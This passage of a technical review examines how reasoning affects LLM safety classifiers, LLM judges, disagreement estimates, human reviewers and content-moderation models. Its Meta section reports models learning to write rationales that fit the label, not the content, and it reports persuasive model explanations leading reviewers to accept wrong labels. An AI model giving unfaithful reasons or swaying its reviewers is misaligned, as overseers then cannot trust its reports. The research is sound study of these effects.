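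Reasoning also corrected many mistakes. In one comparison, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others, which left 453 false alarms. This is a large improvement at a threshold of 0.5. However, the model's average accuracy on the safety task fell slightly, so it presumably missed more unsafe texts. At a strict threshold, the number of false alarms matters less than how high the model scores them.

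The most extreme case was XSTest, a dataset designed to identify overcautious classifiers. With reasoning and the default threshold, the trained classifier detected 97.4% of the unsafe replies. When the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate, it detected none of them with reasoning and 78.2% without it.

### Combining the scores

Chegini and colleagues propose scoring each text both ways and taking the average:

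combined score = (score with reasoning + score without reasoning) / 2

The request that went from 9% to 99% would score about 0.54. It would then rank below any unsafe text that scored 0.9 both ways, so a strict threshold could separate the two again.

Most of the evidence for this remedy comes from checking answers against documents. On questions about Covid-19 research, at a 1% false positive rate, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall of 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged. This set is an exception to the general pattern, since reasoning improved recall even at that strict limit. The model made very few false alarms on it to begin with.

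On the safety task, averaging helped less. For the five ordinary models, recall at the 1% limit stayed within about 3 points of that of direct answers and was sometimes lower. Accuracy was close to that of the better method. A platform with one strict limit would therefore pay for the reasoning for almost no benefit. Averaging makes more sense for a platform that uses the same score at several thresholds, such as a strict one for automatic removal and a looser one for human review.

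An option that takes less compute is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if its certainty meets a threshold, such as 90%. This raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on the chatbot conversations, but direct answers were still better overall at the strict limit.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B's average recall using stated confidence was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Using token probabilities, recall was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it, so reasoning improved the first method but worsened the second. On several test sets, stated confidence caught no unsafe texts at that false positive rate. Models tend to reuse a few numbers, so many safe and unsafe texts share the same top score and no threshold can separate them.

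### One line of reasoning, one narrow score

A similar loss of detail appears when models grade chatbot answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o and three small models score answers from 1 to 9, then checked whether the answer people preferred got the higher score. They compared using the model's most probable score (the mode) with averaging all the scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one (the mean).

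Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of a score of 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 6. Both answers have a mode of 7, but A has the higher mean, at 7.4 compared with 6.9. Across all the tests, which also included direct choices between two answers, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

With the mean, scoring without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases, which covered every combination of four models, two ways of scoring (one answer at a time or both together) and five sets of questions. Leaving out reasoning helped most when small models scored one answer at a time. On the RewardBench benchmark, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

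Reasoning also narrowed the distribution of probability across scores. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench, the standard deviation of this distribution was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Averaging adds little when almost all the probability is on one score. On average, removing the reasoning improved accuracy by 6.5 points when the mean was used as the score, but by only 1.4 when the mode was used.

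The post about the mayor's three-hour speech shows why this happens. Suppose that a model would read the post as mocking in 60% of runs and as sincere in 40%. After a mocking interpretation, it gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.98, and after a sincere one, 0.05. Over many runs, the probability of "sarcastic" is:

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.588 + 0.020 = 0.608

A single run gives either 0.98 or 0.05. Both scores look certain, so a reader can't tell from either one that the model could easily have reached the other interpretation. A direct answer can reflect both interpretations, although it needn't equal the average exactly. Averaging many reasoning runs would recover the 0.61 but take much more compute. Wang and colleagues used one chain per judgement and didn't test this.

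Reasoning usually helped when the model chose the better of two answers without scoring them. On one benchmark, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for grading, was 75.4% accurate with reasoning and 33.4% without. GPT-4o was an exception on RewardBench, where it did better without reasoning. A small model may gain more from reasoning through a comparison than it loses when reasoning makes its probabilities less spread out.

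A wide spread in a model's probabilities is also only a weak sign that people would disagree. On comparisons that several people had judged, the correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities and the spread of human opinion was 0.19 to 0.21 with reasoning and 0.24 to 0.27 without.

### Steadier verdicts with reasoning

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found an advantage of reasoning that accuracy scores don't measure. They gave thirteen models six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. They measured two kinds of inconsistency:

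- **Instability within pairs** is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. Six answers make 15 pairs, so three changed verdicts give 3/15, or 0.2.
- **Violation of a ranking** is the smallest number of verdicts one would have to change to make them all fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates it.

The models normally wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. When the researchers told them to give only the verdict, most became less consistent. On the harder set, where one model had written all six answers, Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few others stayed as consistent or improved. In a separate test, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b became more consistent at higher reasoning effort.

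Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need reasoning more than top models do, but their own ranking makes this less clear. With reasoning, the supposedly weaker Qwen3-30B was inconsistent on 41% of the harder pairs, compared with 47% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 may have lost little consistency without reasoning partly because it wasn't very consistent with it.

A model can also be consistent without being accurate. One that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on both measures. The less consistent of the thirteen models tended to make more errors against human labels, but this doesn't show that removing the reasoning made any particular model less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning had the opposite effect on one kind of inconsistency, making severe sensitivity to answer order more common.

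The narrowing of scores alone can't explain the steadier verdicts. In the mayor example, every run is confident, yet two runs can give opposite labels. Reasoning can make verdicts more consistent only if the model reaches the same interpretation more often. Fixed criteria seem to help. When the models first wrote one set of criteria for each question and then applied it to every pair, instability fell by 16.1%. A codebook could have the same effect in content classification.

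### Predicting how people will split

In all these tests, one answer counts as correct. Ni and colleagues instead tested whether models could predict how much people would disagree about a text. They used posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, online comments labelled for emotion, and pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness. They split the emotion data into three yes/no tasks (positive, negative and ambiguous emotion), which made five tasks.

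They combined four choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Ordinary model answering directly; ordinary model with a chain of thought; reasoning model |
| Model size | 8, 14, 32, 70 or 671 billion parameters |
| Examples | None or five |
| How to get the estimate | Ask for the share of annotators who would say yes; or ask for the most likely label ten times and count |

This gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 settings, although the researchers skipped the repeated questions for the largest models because of the cost. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate its output. Each had an ordinary counterpart built on the same or a closely related base model. Every prompt included the annotation guidelines and told the model to consider ambiguity and differences in culture and background.

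For a text *d*, let p be the share of annotators who said yes and p̂ the model's estimate. The variance p(1 − p) measures disagreement. It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. Two measures compare the model with the annotators:

variance correlation = correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂) across texts

distributional alignment = average of |p − p̂| across texts

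A higher value is better for variance correlation because it means the model predicts disagreement on the texts where people disagreed. Distributional alignment, despite its name, measures the distance between the two shares, so a lower value is better.

The three Gab posts described at the start can serve as an example, with invented estimates from two models.

| Post | Annotators who said "hateful" | Variance | Model A | Model B |
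|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook employees | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The minority that "will outbreed you" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Liberals as animals | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Model A's distributional alignment is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.08. Model B's is (0.05 + 0.45 + 0.15) / 3, or 0.22. The variance correlation is almost 1 for A and about 0.28 for B, which gave a near-certain prediction for the post on which the annotators split evenly. Both models get the majority label right on the other two posts, and the tied post doesn't count, so their ordinary accuracy is the same.

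Both measures are needed to judge an estimate, because a model that predicts 0.2 when the true share is 0.8 gets the variance right but the majority wrong.

### Where people disagreed most

Ni and colleagues ran the tests on 1,000 random texts per task and on 200 contested ones, where between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. On the contested texts, reasoning models beat ordinary ones in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons.

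The table shows distributional alignment on the contested texts when the prompt asked for the share and contained no examples. Each figure is an average over the five model sizes, and lower is better.

| Task | Ordinary, direct | Ordinary, chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
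| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |

Ordinary models with a chain of thought did best on all five tasks. Reasoning models did better than ordinary models answering directly on four of the five, but when the prompt contained examples, they did worse than direct answers on four of the five. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely brought a significant improvement.

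Middling estimates also score well on the contested set. The true share always lies between one third and two thirds, so a model that answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 0.167, which is a smaller error than every average in the table. Some of the advantage of ordinary models may therefore come from generally giving middling estimates, rather than from recognising which posts divide people.

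The random texts are a better test of that skill, and they gave mixed results. With no examples in the prompt, the average variance correlation for hate speech was 0.362 for direct answers, 0.363 with a chain of thought and 0.374 for reasoning models. Reasoning models did worse on chatbot preferences and better on positive emotion. Reasoning models seem to recognise contested posts about as well as ordinary models do, but to understate how evenly people split on the most contested ones.

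To find out why, the researchers read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different estimates. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way, while V3's response considered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, one post claimed that tech companies were meeting in secret to steal the 2018 election and called the left desperate to win the midterms. R1's reasoning was that "the left" isn't a protected group, while V3's response was that people on the left might take offence.

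Considering more points of view doesn't always help. No annotators called a post that read "DEFEND EUROPA" hateful, but an ordinary model with a chain of thought estimated that 60% of them would, and a reasoning model estimated 30%.

Training on human labels often worked better than either kind of reasoning. The researchers trained small classifiers on thousands of texts, each labeled by several people. These classifiers beat the best language model on the contested texts in four of the five tasks, all except hate speech.

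### One label or an estimate of the split

The results conflict less when they are grouped by the question the models had to answer. Ni and colleagues asked two different questions about the same texts. When they asked ten times for the most likely label and took the majority answer, reasoning models beat ordinary ones on F1 in 62.5% of comparisons. When they asked for the share of annotators who would choose each label and derived the majority label from that, reasoning models won only 36%. Reasoning models do better when they have to choose one label, a task that resembles the maths and coding problems in their training.

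Counting a model's labels across repeated runs was a poor way to estimate annotator disagreement. Asking the model directly what share of annotators would choose a label gave a better variance correlation in 95% of comparisons. If a model labels a post hateful in all ten runs, counting gives an estimate of 100%, even if the model would have estimated, when asked, that a third of annotators would disagree.

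This helps to explain how a chain of thought can narrow a model's probabilities and still improve its estimates of disagreement. For the post about the mayor, a model asked to choose a label may write that the thanks are probably mocking, and the probability of "sarcastic" then jumps to 0.98. A model asked to estimate how readers will split can write that some will take the thanks as sincere, and then answer "60%". That answer already expresses the uncertainty, so it doesn't matter that the model gives it a high probability. The safety tests fit this pattern, since reasoning improved QwQ-32B's stated numerical confidence but made its token probabilities less useful.

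Both figures differ from calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence match the reference labels. Ni and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with work by Yoon and colleagues in which reasoning improved calibration. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful, the reference label is "hateful", and a model that gives this label with 100% confidence has no calibration error on that post. But as an estimate of the share of annotators who call the post hateful, its confidence is 40 percentage points too high.

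A strict safety threshold needs a score that ranks nearly all safe texts below the unsafe ones. Chegini and colleagues scored each text against a single reference label, so their results can't show how many of the confident false alarms were on texts that people would also have disagreed about. If annotators had split on the request whose score rose from 9% to 99%, 9% might have been too low and 99% too high. Repeating the test on texts with several labels each would show whether reasoning makes the model falsely certain about clear cases or mostly makes it commit to one answer on disputed ones.

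## How written reasons affect the people who check the labels

Reviewers often check a model's labels before anyone relies on them, and they may see the model's written reason for each label. The reason could help a reviewer spot a wrong label or persuade the reviewer to accept it. Persuasion also makes reviewers accept more correct labels, so an average over all labels can hide the harm. The most useful studies report results separately for correct and incorrect labels.

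### Comparing reviewers with and without help

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign reviewers to groups that see different things beside the same text. For the post thanking Mayor Dunn for a three-hour speech, the groups might be:

| What reviewers see besides the post | What the group shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How well people do alone |
| "Sarcastic" | The effect of the label |
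| "Few people want a three-hour speech" | The effect of a reason when the label is hidden |
| The label and the reason | Whether the reason adds anything to the label |
| One reason for each label | Whether a counterargument makes reviewers more careful |

Many studies have no group that sees only the label, so their results don't show whether the label or the reason persuaded people.

Researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy, their agreement with the model and their over-reliance on it. Agreement is the share of texts on which reviewers choose the model's label, and over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong labels that they accept. A reviewer who accepts every label from a model that is right 80% of the time has 80% accuracy, 100% agreement and 100% over-reliance.

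### Early studies with ChatGPT and GPT-3

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims were true. Some saw only the claim, some also saw passages from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Claims | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
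|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 73 | 74 |
| ChatGPT was right | 61 | 79 | 87 |
| ChatGPT was wrong | 49 | 54 | 35 |

Overall, the explanations helped people as much as the passages did and took them 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no help. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. If the rates in the table held for other models, explanations would help more than passages only when the model was right more than about 70% of the time.

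In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 argue both that each of 100 tweets was hateful and that it was not, using either a direct explanation or a chain of thought. 2,400 people rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5. Without an explanation, tweets with the reference label "not hateful" averaged 3.16 and those with "hateful" averaged 3.96. The table shows how explanations changed these ratings.

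| Explanation | "Not hateful" tweets | "Hateful" tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, for "hateful" | +0.48 | −0.02 |
| Direct, for "not hateful" | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Chain of thought, for "hateful" | +0.09 | +0.43 |
| Chain of thought, for "not hateful" | −0.47 | −0.15 |
| Direct, both sides | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Chain of thought, both sides | −0.03 | +0.15 |

Direct explanations for the wrong label moved ratings by 0.39 and 0.48 points. Chains of thought for the wrong label moved them by 0.09 and 0.15, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted steps to defend a wrong label, and that readers found these steps unsound. A model that chose the wrong label itself might write a more natural argument for it.

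The study also reports that people misclassified about 20% of tweets after reading explanations, meaning that the majority label differed from the one given by people who saw no explanation. Each round used different people, with three ratings per tweet, so some labels would have changed even without explanations. Chains of thought for both sides produced fewer changes, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with them didn't scroll to the end.

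### When a newer assistant is wrong

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested how people report illegal posts. They gave 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed and asked them to choose which provision of German criminal law a post broke. The cases covered hate speech, incitement to crime, banned symbols and drug sales. One group had no AI help, one saw a suggested provision with a short rationale, and one saw arguments for and against several provisions with none preselected. Both AI groups got correct help on one illegal post and a planted error on another.

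| Help | Correct choice when the AI was right (%) | Correct choice when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One provision with a rationale | 86.7 | 46.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0 | 74.0 |

The 28-point gap in the last column is far too large to be chance, but the 4.7-point gap in the other direction may be. If both gaps are real, the single suggestion is the better design only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. On the posts with errors, the two-sided version gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision, but most people still rejected that provision.

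Plausible errors, such as "incitement to crime" for a post that incited hatred, misled people the most. People rejected irrelevant provisions more easily. Reading both sides took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision against 204 when the AI was right.

The experiment had no group that saw a suggested provision without a rationale, so the suggestion alone may have misled people. Every post with AI help was illegal, and the errors were about which law it broke, so the experiment didn't test whether two-sided arguments would help someone clear a lawful post that a model had flagged.

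In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included a group that saw only the answer, though they used science and maths problems, not labels. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to check themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) |
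|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75 | 54 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66 | 51 |
| An argument for the answer | 74 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

According to the abstract, reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. But in the table, the full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. With only 25 people per group, each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so the 7-point advantage of two-sided arguments on wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

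Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model had written the arguments after seeing the answer, so readers preferred a plausible account to the text the answering model had produced.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a larger, preregistered study of 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so a visibly flawed reason can help people catch an error.

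### Faults that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which faults readers notice. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had removed a step from some of the reasoning and added a contradiction or an invented detail to some of the rest. They asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The table shows the percentage who said yes.

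| Reasoning | Verdict matched the reference label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 27 |
| Missing step | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 55 | 82 |
| Invented detail | 51 | 78 |

People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, but not necessarily because they read more carefully. Reports rose by 23 points even for reasoning with no planted fault, about as much as for faulty reasoning. Many readers probably disagreed with the verdict and so blamed the reasoning.

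Fault-free reasoning also didn't persuade people to accept a wrong verdict. Their agreement averaged 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.9 for a right verdict. Most people can judge an everyday moral situation for themselves, but few know which section of the German criminal code covers a post. Reasons may therefore mislead a moderator more about an unfamiliar clause in a long policy than about an obvious insult.

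Missing steps are the most worrying fault because readers caught them least often. They were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models. In moderation, the missing step might be an exemption for people who quote a slur to condemn it. Confident wording also made faults harder to notice. Across all the reasoning, people reported errors in 41% of cases when it was full of words like "clearly" and "definitely", compared with 47% with the original wording.

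Having another model check the reasoning doesn't solve this. The six models caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. A prompt specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% but led to false alarms on half of the fault-free reasoning.

### Showing the reasoning but hiding the label

In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) showed annotators a model's reasoning but hid its label, so they couldn't simply copy it. The study used 500 utterances from conversations and had four annotators for each of two tasks: labelling sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and deciding whether an utterance expressed an opinion. The annotators first labelled everything alone. They then read the model's reasoning about each utterance and could revise their labels, but were instructed to do so only if the reasoning revealed a cue they had missed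 or clarified a borderline case.

The study measures agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Task | Kappa before reading | Kappa after reading | Labels revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74% |
| Opinion | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.05% |

The rise in kappa for sentiment, from 0.76 to 0.98, is surprisingly large for so few revisions. Changing 0.74% of labels can raise the raw agreement between two annotators by at most 1.5 percentage points. That could produce the rise only if chance agreement was already above 93%, which would require at least 96% of the utterances to share one label. In that case, the annotators agreed on more than 98% of utterances before they read any reasoning, and the rise came from about 15 changed labels out of 2,000. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava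 don't report how common each label was.

The greater agreement doesn't show greater accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. The study had no reference labels, and people who read the same reasoning can all move to the same wrong label. It also had no group that took a second look without the reasoning, and a second look alone might have corrected some mistakes.

They consider it unlikely that the model simply pulled people towards its own labels, because revisions went both ways, from negative to positive and the reverse. But a model labels some utterances positive and others negative, so annotators who always moved towards its labels would also revise in both directions. Checking each revision against the model's hidden label would be a better test. Hiding the label may not achieve much anyway, since reasoning that ends "so the thanks are probably mocking" reveals it.

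### How reading reasons first inflates accuracy

Researchers often validate a classifier by having people check a sample of its labels and reporting how often the reviewers agree with the model. If the reviewers read the model's reasoning first, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the labels are right. In *Prompting in the Dark*, people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and so also with each other. High agreement among reviewers who saw the reasoning is therefore not independent evidence either.

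Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts as hateful or not and gets 800 right. Reviewers who label the posts without seeing its output are right 90% of the time, whether or not the model is right. Reviewers who read its reasons first accept 95% of its right labels and 60% of its wrong ones.

| | Reviewers label alone | Reviewers read the reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels they agree with, of 800 | 720 | 760 |
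| Wrong labels they agree with, of 200 | 20 | 120 |
| Model's measured accuracy | 74% | 88% |
| Reviewers' own accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Model's measured accuracy, majority of five reviewers | 79% | 94% |

The model's true accuracy is 80%. When reviewers read its reasons, its measured accuracy rises by 14 points and the reviewers become less accurate. Adding reviewers who have read the same reasons makes the inflation worse. With five such reviewers, each is more likely than not to accept a wrong label, so the majority usually accepts it too. If the five instead work alone, without the reasons, and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is nearly always right and the measured accuracy comes close to the true figure.

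The error can also rank models in the wrong order. A model that labeled only 700 posts correctly would score 93% with a single reviewer if its reasons led people to accept 97% of its correct labels and 85% of its wrong ones.

Suggested labels can influence people's labeling even without written reasons. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had people label quotes from community conversations about Covid-19 with 20 themes. The majority label from five annotators served as the reference. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed the substantive findings. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. People didn't work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

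Some of the extra agreement could be real improvement, if GPT-4 noticed themes that people had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to test this, and a researcher who saw only the 0.79 could not tell improvement from persuasion.

The remedy is to have people label first and see the model's output afterwards, as the annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes from text. The researcher can measure the model's accuracy against the first labels and use the second look to find mistakes. The model's output revealed some in that study. For example, annotators had missed that an Italian speaker who said something didn't look vegetarian might be vegetarian.

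### What reasons can add

A written reason can reveal a mistake that the label alone doesn't show. If a model labels a post about liberals hateful because "liberals are a protected group", a moderator can see that the model has misapplied Meta's policy, which doesn't list political allegiance. If it labels the post about the mayor sincere on the grounds that the writer admires her stamina, someone who knows that the writer campaigned against her can supply the missing context. If the same mistaken reason recurs across many posts, the guideline itself may be unclear.

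These uses depend on a reviewer who knows the rule or the context and has time to check. *Prompting in the Dark* points out that people may not read and verify an explanation if the effort seems greater than the benefit. Explanations can also exaggerate. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated a system's explanations of why texts were hate speech, and some of their comments noted that the explanations made a text sound more toxic than it was.

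Reasons also matter to the person whose post a platform removes. The label "hateful" alone gives them little to dispute, but they can answer a reason such as "The post attacks people for their nationality," perhaps by showing that they were quoting someone else in order to object. If the reason isn't faithful, however, they may refute it without addressing whatever led the model to the label. So whoever decides the appeal needs to apply the rule to the post again, not only check whether the stated reason is correct.

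## Reasoning classifiers in content moderation systems

Large platforms moderate under long written policies. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 26,000 words in Meta's policy and 3,000 in Bluesky's. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled under the policy, not from the policy text itself, so a new rule requires new labels and retraining. To avoid the delay this causes, companies first put the policy in a prompt for a reasoning model, and then began training models to reason about policies.

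### The policy in the prompt

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for this purpose. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes its reasoning and then a verdict. An invented prompt might be:

> Policy: Remove posts that mock a named person. Mockery of public officials is allowed.
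> Post: Another three-hour speech from Mayor Dunn. Where would we be without her?

The model might write that the post mocks the mayor, that a mayor is a public official, and that the policy's exemption for posts about public officials therefore applies. If the platform deleted that exemption, the verdict should change without retraining.

OpenAI developed the gpt-oss-safeguard models from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it trained with reinforcement learning by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models on a private test that gives them several policies at once, and on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot requests.

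| Model | Right under every policy (%) | ToxicChat F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5 | 76.7 |

The first column looks low because a single mistake makes the whole item count as wrong. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

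Every model in the table can reason, so the 14-point gain over gpt-oss-120b comes from training on policy labelling. The table doesn't include results for models answering without reasoning or for a conventional classifier. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its models when those are given only the policy. It also warns that the models' reasoning may contain made-up content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

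*LPG* (2026), a later design, addresses a related problem. According to the paper, models that reason freely tend to apply the policy superficially and rely on what earlier training taught them to consider unsafe, which is again the task prior. Detailed policies still have an effect. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to a bare list of label definitions, models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%.

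### Reinforcement learning at Meta

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three yes/no tasks drawn from Meta's production data and identified only as Task1, Task2 and Task3. The prompt contains the content, account details such as follower count, and the policy divided into steps. The model reasons through the steps, then gives an answer for each and a conclusion.

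During training, the model answers each prompt several times. A program gives each answer a reward *R*, and the training makes answers more likely if they beat the average for their group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose six of eight answers have the right label and earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the label.

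This helps explain why models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained in the ordinary way on tens of thousands of labelled examples. On Task1, training on the 61 examples where a model's sampled answers had disagreed gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for training on all 677. Needing fewer labels matters at Meta, where expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week.

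The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of computation. It is also sensitive to its settings, so a poorly tuned run could make it look ineffective. On Task1, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 increased recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81.

The reasoning got worse when the reward depended only on the final label. It shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often became a near-empty remark followed by "true" or "false". Measured factual errors fell, but mainly because the model made fewer statements that could be wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model increasingly wrote rationales to fit the label instead of reasoning from the content. Training the model on examples first kept the reasoning orderly, but more of its claims then had no basis in the policy.

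They responded by also rewarding length and, through a rubric, the quality of the reasoning. The table shows F1 on Task1.

| Model | Label and format | Plus length | Plus length and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Longer reasoning did not improve Qwen3-8B's score, but rewarding the content of the reasoning raised it by 12 points, from 0.49 to 0.61. The intervals around these scores overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The rubric also gives the model more information about how to apply the policy than a bare label does, and that information might have helped a model that answered directly. Training a model to satisfy a grader may also just make its reasoning more plausible. By contrast, OpenAI put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning.

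Meta's models also produced scores bunched near 0 and 1, the pattern that hurts recall at a 1% false positive rate. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores from several sampled lines of reasoning about the same content. On Task2, this raised recall at 90% precision by up to 5 points, and four samples were enough for the full gain.

### Training on reasoning and writing it

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built GuardReasoner to screen requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. They had GPT-4o write reasoning for about 127,000 examples with known labels. This resembles the first step of explain-then-annotate, except that the explanations become training data. In a second phase, they trained the model to prefer its correct answers on examples it had sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

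The largest version averaged an F1 of 84.1 across three tasks. Two classifiers that don't reason scored lower, with 63.3 for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on the same base model, and 82.0 for WildGuard. The largest version wrote about 260 tokens per query and took 36 milliseconds, while a label-only version wrote 17 tokens and took 14 milliseconds.

The paper's label-only baseline is suspiciously weak, which may make reasoning look more valuable than it is. Trained on the same four sources, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.3 with reasoning and 67.5 without it. But a label-only model trained on just one of those sources scored 78.9. Adding the other sources lowered the label-only score by 11 points, mostly because the model became much worse at detecting refusals.

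Na (2026) repeated the comparison in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and GuardReasoner's training data, and removed only the reasoning for the label-only version. Both versions had an average F1 of 81.4, whereas the corresponding label-only baseline in the GuardReasoner paper had scored 74.7. A classifier with 395 million parameters that writes no text reached 82.9 with about a hundredth of the computation. When Na had the reasoning model write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs.

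Liu and colleagues also had three people relabel a sample of the texts that GuardReasoner had apparently misclassified. These annotators could see its predictions and explanations. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while that of GPT-4o with a chain of thought rose from 78.0 to 81.3. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the corrected scores favour GuardReasoner because the annotators reviewed only its apparent errors and its explanations may have persuaded them.

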